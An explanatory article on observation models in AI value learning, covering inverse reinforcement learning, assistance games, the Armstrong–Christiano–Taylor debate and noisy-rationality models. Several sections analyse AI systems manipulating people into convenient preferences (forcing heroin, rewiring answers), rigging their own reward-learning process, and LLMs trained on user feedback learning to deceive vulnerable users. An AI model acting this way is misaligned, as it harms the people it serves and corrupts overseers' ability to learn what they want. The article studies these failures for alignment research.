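# Observation models in value learning: inferring what people want from what they say and choose

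## What an observation model is and why learning preferences needs one

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment research in which an AI system infers what people want from what they say and do, so that nobody has to write out their wishes in full beforehand. The system cannot observe these wants, called latent preferences, directly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this approach in a post on goal inference.

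An observation model gives the probability of each utterance or choice under each set of preferences a person might have. Inferring preferences requires one because the evidence alone does not supply these probabilities. Suppose a guest takes the tea that a host offers. Whether this shows that the guest likes tea depends on how likely guests who like tea are to accept it, and on how likely guests who would rather have coffee are to accept it too.

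### Bayes' rule and a cup of tea

Bayesian inference expresses uncertainty as probabilities and revises them when evidence arrives. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, and the posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(preference | observation) = P(observation | preference) × P(preference) / P(observation)

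The vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the total probability of the observation, summed over all the preferences being considered, which makes the posteriors add up to one. The observation model supplies the likelihood.

The host knows nothing about the guest, so the prior is 0.5 that the guest prefers tea and 0.5 that they prefer coffee. Both drinks are in the kitchen. The host offers tea, and the guest takes it. The host first assumes that guests take the drink they prefer 90% of the time (the plain-choice model). Under this model, a tea-lover takes the tea with probability 0.9 and a coffee-lover with probability 0.1, so the posterior probability that the guest prefers tea is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90.

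Assume instead that guests accept whatever the host offers 80% of the time, and otherwise behave as in the plain-choice model. Under this polite-guest model, a tea-lover takes the tea with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, and a coffee-lover with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The posterior probability that the guest is a tea-lover is then 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.82), or about 0.54, compared with 0.9 under the plain-choice model. The prior and the guest's choice are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the observation model.

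How much an accepted cup should shift the host's belief depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 9 to 1 in the plain-choice model and about 1.2 to 1 in the polite-guest model. If each visit is independent given the guest's preference, the ratios multiply, so a little over twelve accepted cups under the polite-guest model provide as much evidence as one under the plain-choice model. More data can therefore make up for a weak signal, provided the model is right. A host who applies the plain-choice model to polite guests will be 99% sure of a guest's preference after two accepted cups, when the correct figure is 59%.

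If the guest refuses, however, the posterior for tea falls to 0.10 under both models, because only a guest who is not being polite refuses, and the models give the same odds for such a guest. A mistake in an observation model can therefore be harmless for one observation and serious for another.

Any Bayesian scheme for learning values has three parts: a space of possible preferences with a prior over it, a model of how observations depend on those preferences, and updating by Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a flight-recommendation task from Qiu and colleagues that has all three. An assistant starts with a prior over a user's fixed preference. In each round, it recommends a flight, sees which option the user liked best, and updates. The paper compares language models with an ideal Bayesian assistant on this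 task. The comparison makes sense because the task stipulates that the assistant always sees the user's most preferred option, which is not guaranteed with real users.

### From rewards to behaviour and back

Most research on value learning represents preferences as a reward function, a numerical score over states, actions or outcomes. Hand-written reward functions are easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a textbook case in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

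In reinforcement learning, a system looks for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, while in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) it infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998 as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. The early algorithms in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. This assumption is already an observation model, and a severe one, because it gives probability zero to every mistake. Even with this assumption, Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour, and they used heuristics to choose one.

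In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) kept the whole set of possible reward functions and assigned probabilities to them. They show why this is needed with a small environment in which one action leads from a state back to itself with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. An expert who keeps taking that action may value any of the three states. Bayesian IRL uses the expert's actions as evidence to update a prior over reward functions. The prior can include what is already known, for example by concentrating rewards near zero when most states are probably worth nothing.

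For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and is more likely to choose an action the greater its long-run value (usually called the noisy-rationality model). They also assume that the expert is not exploring and does not change policy over time, which lets them multiply the probabilities of separate actions, as with the cups of tea. In simulated environments of 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But the experts in those tests were two programs that came close to the assumed model. One stopped just short of learning the optimal policy, and the other planned slightly less far ahead than it should have. The result therefore supports the inference procedure but does not show how well the likelihood describes people.

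*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Bayesian IRL can use different models of the expert, each of which gives a different likelihood function. The evidence also doesn't have to be a demonstration. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret comparing options, pushing a robot away and even switching it off as choices that carry information about the reward. Each of these needs its own account of what the person would have done if their preferences had been different.

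### When the person knows that the system is learning

In IRL, the system watches a person from outside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in using it directly for alignment. The first is that a robot that learns from a person's mornings that coffee is desirable could come to want coffee itself, when it should fetch coffee for the person. The second concerns the observation model. IRL assumes that people act efficiently, as though nobody were learning from them, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee will instead explain steps, point out the spare filters and let the robot try.

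Their proposal is the assistance game, which they call cooperative IRL. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The human knows the reward function, and the robot has only a prior over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior. Everything the robot needs to take from the human's past actions therefore passes through its observation model. (They themselves use the phrase "observation model" for something else, the fact that only the human sees the reward parameter.)

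A small game from the paper shows how the human's behaviour can make that model wrong. The human can make two items, in any mixture of paperclips and staples. Afterwards the robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Say that a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Acting alone, the human does best by making two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes the human is an expert acting alone learns from this only that a paperclip is worth more than 0.5. If it began with a uniform prior, it now estimates the value at 0.75 and makes ninety paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.04, because the robot can only interpret this as indifference and will make fifty of each. A sensible human therefore has a reason to depart from the robot's observation model. Hadfield-Menell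 and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to do this.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* how the simpler model can lead a robot to the wrong goal. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the human's shape can continue only with a block at the side, while the other shape can continue at the side or on top. The human places a block at the side. If the robot assumes a flawless builder who ignores it, the likelihoods are 1 and ½, so a prior of 0.25 for the human's shape rises only to 0.40, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. When the prior is below one third, nothing the human can do at that point prevents this. In the class of games they study, a robot that instead models the human as choosing blocks partly to inform it can identify the goal in a single step, even though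 the human makes the same move.

### Prediction, and rules that read values off behaviour

An observation model differs from a good predictor of behaviour, though the two are easy to confuse. In a forum post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) argues that a purely predictive model captures what people will do but is useless for finding out what they value. He says learning their values also requires a model with estimates of their rationality, biases and knowledge.

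The tea example supports his point. Suppose a host has learned from long experience that 90% of guests take the tea. The host would see this if every guest preferred tea and the plain-choice model held, but also if half of them preferred coffee and the polite-guest model held, since the average of 0.98 and 0.82 is 0.90. The host can use the figure to decide how much tea to buy, but not to decide whether the guests would be happier with coffee. Similarly, predicting what people choose is enough to imitate them, but not to improve on what they do. *What is ambitious value learning?* observes that much work on IRL aims at imitation. Imitation can at best match human performance, and the post's author adds in the comments that doing better than people would do for themselves requires a good model of the mistakes they make.

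An observation model combined with a prior yields predictions, and Christiano, replying to Armstrong, thought it odd to keep two models. He wrote that the usual Bayesian approach has a single model of behaviour in which values appear as hidden structure. A purely predictive model may have no such structure.

An observation model also differs from a fixed rule, such as "whatever people say about their preferences is true" or "whoever takes tea prefers tea". Christiano called the rule about statements an ad-hoc algorithm that more or less abandons the Bayesian approach. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that it is perfectly Bayesian to assume that people are perfectly rational and fit a utility function (a score for outcomes, much like a reward function) to what they do. But this gives absurd results. It implies that a person who reports at gunpoint that they are maximally happy enjoys being threatened.

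For a single cup, the rule gives the same answer as an observation model with likelihoods of 1 and 0. They differ when the guest takes tea on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday. Someone following the rule changes the verdict, but someone using likelihoods of 1 and 0 has no hypothesis left unless the list includes tastes such as "tea on Mondays, coffee on Tuesdays". Including such tastes leads to the over-complicated utility functions that Armstrong mentions. With the plain-choice model, the two days cancel out and the posterior returns to 0.5, which seems the sensible answer.

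### The difficulty and the bet

The host cannot infer the 80% figure for politeness from one accepted cup, or even from the long-run rate of acceptance. The host could ask the guests, but polite guests may give polite answers, so the host would need an observation model for the answers too. This hardly matters for tea, but a system meant to learn what people want across their lives would need a model that covers error, habit, ignorance, tact and much else.

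Most of the discussion under Armstrong's post is about whether such a system would manipulate people into confirming convenient preferences, but Armstrong also remarked there that he had not seen a decent Bayesian approach proposed. Christiano agreed in part. He wrote that specifying a model of how observations relate to preferences is "very difficult", but that both IRL and Armstrong's own writing take one as given. He said IRL researchers do expect to be able to build "good-enough models", and that anyone who doubts they can should say so, because that would be a much more direct criticism of IRL on its own terms.

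Bayesian value learning depends on the second half of that remark being right. Christiano was reporting it as the view of others. Discussing a model with values as its hidden structure further down the same thread, he says he is "skeptical that it will be possible". His report is also one person's impression of a field, though other comments give it some support. One commenter relayed that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author on the assistance-game paper, was planning work on models with joint hypotheses about a person's reward function and psychology. Another, who had worked on IRL, thought that the algorithms were never meant to capture human values in full, only short-term and instrumental preferences. That is a much lower standard, and what counts as "good enough" depends on what the learned preferences are for.

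Ten years later, researchers are still working on the model's foundations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats modelling humans correctly as a means to identifying the reward function, and notes that several earlier attempts to model human uncertainty or suboptimality assume that the person's policy never changes. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) addresses the more basic question of whether a model of someone's bias can be identified from their behaviour at all.

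## Whether preferences come before the AI's actions or depend on them

The tea calculations assumed that the guest's taste existed before the host's offer and that the offer did not change it. An AI that acts while it learns might change people's preferences or what they say about them. Armstrong's 2016 post on cooperative IRL started an argument, mainly with Christiano and the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, about whether a value-learning system would have a reason to cause such changes.

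*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict in any agent that learns its values while it acts. The agent acts on its current values, so it has a motive to interfere with the process that will give it new ones.

### The robot that wants to hear "home"

In the 2016 thread, Armstrong illustrated the problem with a robot that has to make a delivery either to a person's home or to their office. He wrote its goal as

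w = I_u × u + I_v × v

where u rewards home delivery, v rewards office delivery, and the indicators I_u and I_v add up to one. The indicators contain the learning process. Suppose that I_u is 1 if the person says "home delivery" when asked. The office trip takes more energy, and the robot loses reward for using energy. If it can, the robot will therefore force the person to say "home delivery", because that makes the cheap trip the correct one. Armstrong did not think that a richer account of human irrationality would help. He expected the agent to push terms like "bias" and "bounded rationality" towards whatever meaning made its reward easiest to earn.

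Christiano replied that this was a strange model to write down, and that a causal model in which latent preferences come first and the person's words are among their effects would be far more natural. A robot with that model attributes an answer it forced to the forcing, so it learns nothing from the answer about where the person wants the delivery. Taylor made the same point about cooperative IRL, which she understood to treat the true utility function as a historical fact.

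Christiano also argued that a badly wrong model would not produce the behaviour. Suppose the designers assume that anyone who says they like death really does, and the AI could easily cause a person to say it. If the AI would take the forced statement as evidence, it must be failing to recognise its own part in producing it, and so it has no reason to force it. Christiano wrote that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that manipulates people like this. He saw only two ways to get one. Designers could dictate how the AI updates on what it observes without specifying a model, or they could make the person's preferences an effect of the AI's actions. He did not think anyone would do either.

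### Conservation of expected evidence

Christiano's reply depends on a property of Bayesian updating called conservation of expected evidence. Someone about to receive evidence can expect their beliefs to move, but they cannot expect them to move in a particular direction, because if they did they should have moved already. Write θ for the person's preference, a for the AI's action and o for what the person then says. The property is

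Σ_o P(o | a) × P(θ | o, a) = P(θ | a) = P(θ)

The left-hand side takes the posterior after each possible report and weights it by how likely the AI thinks that report is. The sum collapses to P(θ | a) only if the same model supplies both the predictions and the posteriors. The last step holds only if the AI's action leaves the preference as it was. When both conditions are met, no action can raise the expected probability of a convenient preference. (Mathematicians call such a sequence of beliefs a martingale.)

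In Taylor's numerical example, an AI can give a person heroin or refrain, and the person then says whether they like it. The prior probability that they like heroin is 0.4. Receiving it is worth +5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who does not, and going without is worth 0. The person's report is correct 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug.

On the prior alone, administering heroin is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, so the AI refrains. The report that follows cannot change this:

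- The person says they like it with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The posterior that they do is then 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, and the heroin has an expected value of about +2.27.
- The person says they dislike it with probability 0.56. The posterior that they like it is then 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14, and the expected value is about −3.57.

Weighted by the probability of each report, the posteriors average 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40, which is the prior, and the expected values average 1 − 2 = −1. The AI knows that a favourable report would raise its estimate, but it gives that report only a 44% chance. If it could hear the report before deciding, it would administer the drug only after a favourable one, and the plan would be worth 0.44 × 2.27, or +1. An AI of this kind therefore benefits from hearing an honest answer but would gain nothing by forcing one.

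Taylor pointed out that the AI wrongly predicts that a person who has just received heroin would probably still say they dislike it. She asked Armstrong whether he was worried that such a model would predict badly and that the AI would eventually replace it.

### Two models that disagree

To get the behaviour Armstrong feared, Taylor reconstructed an AI that keeps two models. A predictive model P gives the probability of each report, and a separate model Q interprets the report once it arrives. The AI scores an action by

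score(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) × Σ_θ Q(θ | o, a) × U_θ(a)

where U_θ(a) is the value of the action to a person with preference θ. Let Q be the model above, with its prior of 0.4 and its 80% accuracy, and let P be a better predictor that has learned that people given heroin always say they like it. The unfavourable report now has probability zero, so the score for administering heroin is 1 × 2.27, or about +2.3. Refraining still scores 0, and the AI administers the drug. Taylor gave the formula without working out this case, so the figure of 2.3 is arithmetic on her formula with her numbers.

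P does not need to be certain for this to happen. The score is positive whenever P gives the favourable report a probability above 11/18, or about 61%, while Q implies 44%. The AI knows that it will soon put the probability at 0.73, yet it holds it at 0.40 now. This violates conservation of expected evidence, and it happens because the predictions come from P and the posteriors from Q. The failure disappears if Q includes the information in P. If Q also assumes that people given heroin say they like it whatever their preference, both likelihoods are 1, so the report carries no information, the posterior stays at 0.40 and administering the drug is worth −1 again.

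Taylor called this design inconsistent with the literature on IRL and cooperative IRL, and said that as far as she knew nobody had advocated it. That seems right for explicitly Bayesian systems, but training on user feedback has much the same structure. The interpretation of the feedback is fixed, since a thumbs-up always counts as a good outcome, while the model learns by trial and error what actually makes users give one. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behave properly with everyone else. The experiment is evidence against Christiano's expectation that nobody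 would build the other kind of system, but not against his argument, because the users were simulated and the models were not doing Bayesian inference over preferences.

### If people are always right

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction. In his version, the interpreting model is that people always take the best action, and the predictive model is that a person given heroin will take more, while a person not given it will not. We can reconcile the two by supposing that people like heroin if someone forces it on them. That condition need not mention the AI, since it could be some unrelated event that happens only when the AI forces the drug on someone. The earlier example of a person who reports happiness at gunpoint has the same structure, though a sensible model would treat that report as a lie.

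This version is consistent and satisfies conservation of expected evidence. The AI will force the drug only if it already believes the person has the odd preference, which requires either a strange prior or evidence. Such evidence is easy to come by. Suppose the AI starts with a probability of 0.39 that a person likes heroin, 0.60 that they dislike it and 0.01 that they like it only when forced. It then sees records in which the person declined heroin when left alone and asked for more after someone had forced a dose on them. A perfectly rational person who simply liked heroin would not have declined it, and one who simply disliked it would not have asked for more. One such pair of choices raises the probability of the odd preference from 0.01 to 1, and forcing the drug is then worth +5.

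Allowing for mistakes only slows this down. If people choose what they prefer 80% of the time, each pair of choices has probability 0.64 under the odd preference and 0.16 under either of the others. After three pairs, the probability of the odd preference has reached 0.39, and forcing the drug is worth about +1.3.

Another possible hypothesis is that the person dislikes heroin, but a forced dose makes them ask for more anyway. This fits the records exactly as well as the odd preference does. If it has a prior of 0.01, taken from the prior on plain dislike, the two hypotheses cancel out in the expected value, and the AI never forces the drug, however many records it sees. With a prior of 0.005, the AI would eventually force it.

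Armstrong is therefore right about what the AI would do, but his rejoinder does not show an AI steering its own learning. The AI has drawn a false conclusion from past choices and acts on it. Armstrong made a similar point when he wrote that influencing people is impossible if they are perfectly reliable, but that assuming they are leads to behaviour that looks like influence under other assumptions. Taylor agreed that an AI that had already manipulated someone into liking heroin would conclude that they wanted it. The remedy is an observation model that allows for the drug's effect on choices, together with some reason to favour that explanation over the explanation that the person likes being forced. Observing the choices cannot provide that reason, since both explanations predict them equally well.

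### Why conservation is not enough

Three months before the exchange, Armstrong (2016) argued in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* that an AI could respect the conservation rule and still behave terribly. He imagined an AI that updates on people's answers to questions, and listed things it could do without biasing the expected update. It could refrain from asking, ask casually or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or a robot that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. If the two answers start out equally likely, they remain so in every case.

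Christiano's causal model deals with part of this. An AI that knows the answers are random will ignore them, and one that knows they are reversed will reverse them back, so neither robot helps it learn. An AI has a reason to use the robots only if it follows a rule that lets the answer settle what is right, however the answer came about. But conservation only constrains beliefs, so any reason to count rewiring people as a harm has to come from the preferences the AI is learning about.

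Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned the distinction into definitions. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given a complete history of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, so that the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

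P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

where R is a reward function and μ ranges over the possible environments. This is the fixed latent preference of the 2016 thread in a more general form. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function comes out the same whatever policy the agent follows, which is the conservation property. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not hold.

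In the running example, a child is choosing between banking, which offers a reward of 10, and medicine, which offers a reward of 1. The child adopts the career recommended by the first parent they ask. If the child knows that both parents would recommend the same career, but not which one, asking either parent reveals an answer that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other, the child can't improve the odds of hearing "banker" by choosing whom to ask, and the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the correct career depends on whom the child asks. If the child knows that the parents would give these answers, the process is also riggable, because the child can pick the career by picking which parent to ask.

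A chess example shows what can go wrong with an unriggable process. A coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns its reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that makes the reward depend on its opponent's colour winning instead. With or without this action, the chance that a white victory earns the reward is one half, so the conservation property holds. The agent takes the action because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

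Riggable processes are worse because they can lead an AI to choose an action that is worse whichever reward function is correct. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is correct. A child who knows that she will say "banker" still asks her, for a reward of 9 instead of the 1 that would result from asking the father. Yet asking her is the worse action whether the correct career is banker or doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to a choice like this after at most one relabelling of its reward functions. In the discussion under an earlier post on the same idea, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, one reply attributes the problem to what the human says being "something the AI can rig".

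They also trained simple agents on a small grid, stipulating that the mother's answer was correct. When both parents would say "doctor", and the agent could know this, it learned not to ask. Until it asked, its reward function gave banker and doctor equal weight, so it went straight for the money. This earned 4.9 under the agent's own reward function but −0.1 under the true one, where 0.9 was possible. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer, earning 5.2 under its own reward function and 2.45 under the true one. An agent that treated the mother's answer as the fact to be discovered earned 5.0.

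That last agent defined the correct reward by what would have happened under some default policy, a repair that works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on. This repair requires designers to settle a great deal beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to start with a rough observation model and correct it later.

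### Preferences that change

Fixed preferences would do what Christiano claimed for them, but people's preferences change, and AI systems may be one cause. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants wrote advice for a person facing a dilemma while a language model supported their reasoning. Earlier experiments had found that deliberately biased assistants influenced people, but this model was meant to be a non-directive thinking partner. The interaction still temporarily shifted participants' value priorities towards a personal focus. Because the evidence comes from participants' own reports, deciding whether their values changed or only their answers would require an observation model.

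Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that preferences are fixed. The usual formal setting for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ (covering preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the AI's actions can change. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to the person's earlier reward function and bad according to their current one.

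In the paper's main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see them, but once exposed, he always does. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, and each later one is worth +100 by his new ones. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step breaks even at the second step, so over any longer horizon its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

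The fixed-preference approach corresponds most closely to judging everything by Bob's initial preferences. This protects him in the example, and it preserves the conservation property, since nothing the AI does on Tuesday can change what Bob wanted on Monday. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, an AI with this objective will try to keep him one, and to make him one again if he changes. The approach also doesn't always leave preferences unchanged. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his later preferences score each step at −10.

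A defender of fixed preferences could reply that θ is just another part of the world, and that an AI could learn one unchanging function giving what Bob would want in each condition. Carroll and colleagues consider adding θ to the state and find that it leaves the normative question where it was. An AI could know with certainty what both versions of Bob want and still not know what to show him. They compare eight objectives:

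| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Often rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| Initial reward | The person as they start out | Locks preferences in, or makes the later person miserable |
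| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people to do better than that, and can still encourage influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current person, one step ahead | Limits ability, and still rewards clickbait |
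| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that designers choose as correct | Someone has to make the choice, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person the AI could bring about, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | May permit only inaction |

The natural-shifts objective resembles the envelope filled in while the agent is switched off, and it has the same limitation. A therapy chatbot or a tutor is useful because it changes people in ways that would not have happened without it.

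Another possibility is to infer something more stable than ordinary preferences. In the 2016 thread, Christiano described his impression of Russell's view, based on a single conversation that he said he might have misunderstood. On this view, people have preferences about how to deliberate, and an IRL agent should learn to deliberate in a way they endorse. If a person's preference about how to change their mind were fixed, their first-order preferences could change and Bayesian inference would still have a stable target. But Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their framework cannot directly express preferences about deliberation. The observation model would also have to link them to behaviour even more remotely than it links ordinary preferences.

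Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the AI already knows every version of the person's reward function and how its own actions move the person from one to another. In practice, the AI would have to learn all this from behaviour. They think the assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even when the inference is perfect. Value learning therefore needs an observation model that can distinguish a changed preference from a changed report. Separately, someone has to decide which preferences count, because the likelihood can't determine that.

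According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), current methods assume stationary preferences in at least two ways, by adopting one set of values as a permanent target and by personalising an assistant to the preferences it currently infers. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences is not a sufficient test, because a system that respects people and one that shapes what they want can both pass it.

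Influencing people can also help a system infer what they want. Systems trained on human comparisons assume some formula linking a person's reward function to the comparisons they make. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to influence people so that their comparisons fit this formula better. The paper keeps the true reward function separate from the formula, so in principle a designer could make the observation model more accurate without changing what anyone wants.

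## Choices as evidence: the noisy-rationality model

The tea example used an invented figure for how often guests take the drink they prefer. Researchers usually replace such figures with a formula that calculates the probability of each choice from the rewards of the available options. The most common formula comes from psychology and economics, where researchers used it decades before anyone applied it to AI.

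### Three models of a person choosing

Let C be the choice set, the options the model assumes the person was choosing among, and let r(c) be the reward of option c under a candidate reward function r. If people always choose perfectly,

P(c | r, C) = 1/k if c is one of the k best options in C under r, and 0 otherwise.

If a person always chooses the option with the highest reward, then choosing c* from a set C shows that r(c*) ≥ r(c) for every c in C. The early IRL algorithms made this assumption, under which a single mistake by the person permanently rules out the true reward function.

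The noisy-rationality model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, makes mistakes possible but rarer the more they cost:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(c′))

The sum runs over the options in C, and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose two options have rewards 2 and 1. At β = 0, the person chooses each with probability 50%. At β = 1, they choose the better option with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%, and at β = 5 with probability 99%. As β grows without limit, this probability approaches 100%. Only the difference between rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same percentages. The host's assumption that guests take their preferred drink 90% of the time means that β multiplied by the reward difference is about 2.2.

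Behaviour that unfolds over time needs something more, because the value of an action depends on what the person does next. Ramachandran and Amir put Q*(s, a) in place of r(c). This is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a in state s and act optimally from then on. Their model therefore has people err now but plan as if they will never err again. The maximum causal entropy model applies the noise at every step:

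π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a))

π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ discounts later rewards. A person who follows this rule maximises expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy (randomness) of their choices, so extra options have value even when they are no better than the existing ones. Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought maximum entropy into IRL in 2008. Ziebart's later causal version covers environments involving chance, where people cannot choose a whole course of events in advance and have to respond as things happen.

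The two sequential models can make different predictions. Suppose the left door leads to one corridor and the right door leads to two. Every corridor is worth 1, and there is no discounting. Ramachandran and Amir's model gives each door a probability of one half. The maximum-entropy model gives each corridor a probability of one third, so the person goes right two thirds of the time, whatever β is.

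Several groups with different motivations arrived at the exponential form around the same time, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). It is still the default. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard model and uses Ramachandran and Amir's version.

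### Where the exponential comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the form in 1959 from an axiom called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a short version of the argument, which assumes that the odds of choosing a over b are some increasing function ψ of the difference in reward. The odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so ψ(x + y) = ψ(x) × ψ(y). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(x) = exp(βx). The argument needs at least three options. With two, many other curves satisfy the axiom, so the argument gives no special support to the exponential in pairwise comparisons, where AI developers use it most.

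The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula by assuming that people always take the option with the highest utility, but that part of this utility is invisible to the observer and varies from occasion to occasion. The formula follows if the invisible parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. On this account, the person who takes the option worth 1 chose correctly, for a reason that the reward function leaves out. An assistant should correct people's errors but respect their unrecorded wants, even though the formula is the same whichever of these the noise consists of.

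Jeon and colleagues offer a third derivation. If we know only that a person's choices earn, on average, a reward within ε of the best possible, the formula is the most random distribution consistent with that knowledge. A larger ε means a lower β.

None of these derivations is based on observations of people, and Pitis intends the axioms as advice on how an artificial agent should choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that the noisy-rationality model represents an inability to optimise, so modelling someone who is still finding out what they like requires a further assumption, such as that their estimates improve over time.

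### The rationality parameter

In the formula, β appears only as a multiplier of reward, so rewards of 2 and 1 at β = 5 predict the same behaviour as rewards of 10 and 5 at β = 1. Choices therefore reveal only the product of β and reward. A guest who takes tea 99% of the time may strongly prefer it, or may prefer it slightly and choose carefully, so a host cannot tell from choices alone which of two guests has the stronger preference.

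*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning a task whose reward is already known. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by assigning people a goal, asking for feedback in line with it, and finding the β that best explained their answers. They used four goals, with five pieces of feedback on each. This method measures how well people pursue an assigned goal, which may differ from how well they pursue their own.

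A wrong β can do harm even though the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. A Bayesian system also has a prior over rewards, including how large they are likely to be. Once the prior has fixed the scale, β determines how much weight the system gives each choice.

Overestimating β can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a guest prefers tea by one unit and has a β of 1, so that they take coffee 27% of the time. The host thinks the guest is equally likely to prefer tea by one unit or coffee by one unit, and then sees the guest take coffee. The host becomes 73% sure that the guest prefers coffee if they assume the correct β, but over 99% sure if they assume a β of 5. If the true β is 5 and the host assumes 1, the host needs to see the guest take five cups of tea to reach the confidence that one would have justified, but is rarely misled because the guest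 rarely takes coffee.

Bajgar and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds in 2026. They simulated experts at four values of β, from random to optimal, and ran their inference method on each expert assuming each of the four values in turn, over 30 random seeds. They compared how much probability the expert and the learner placed on the best action. With a single demonstration, the method did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it was. With 7 or 15 demonstrations, the correct value mattered more, but slightly underestimating β still did less harm than overestimating it. The result appears in supplementary material that may not have gone through peer review, and the simulated experts followed the assumed formula exactly.

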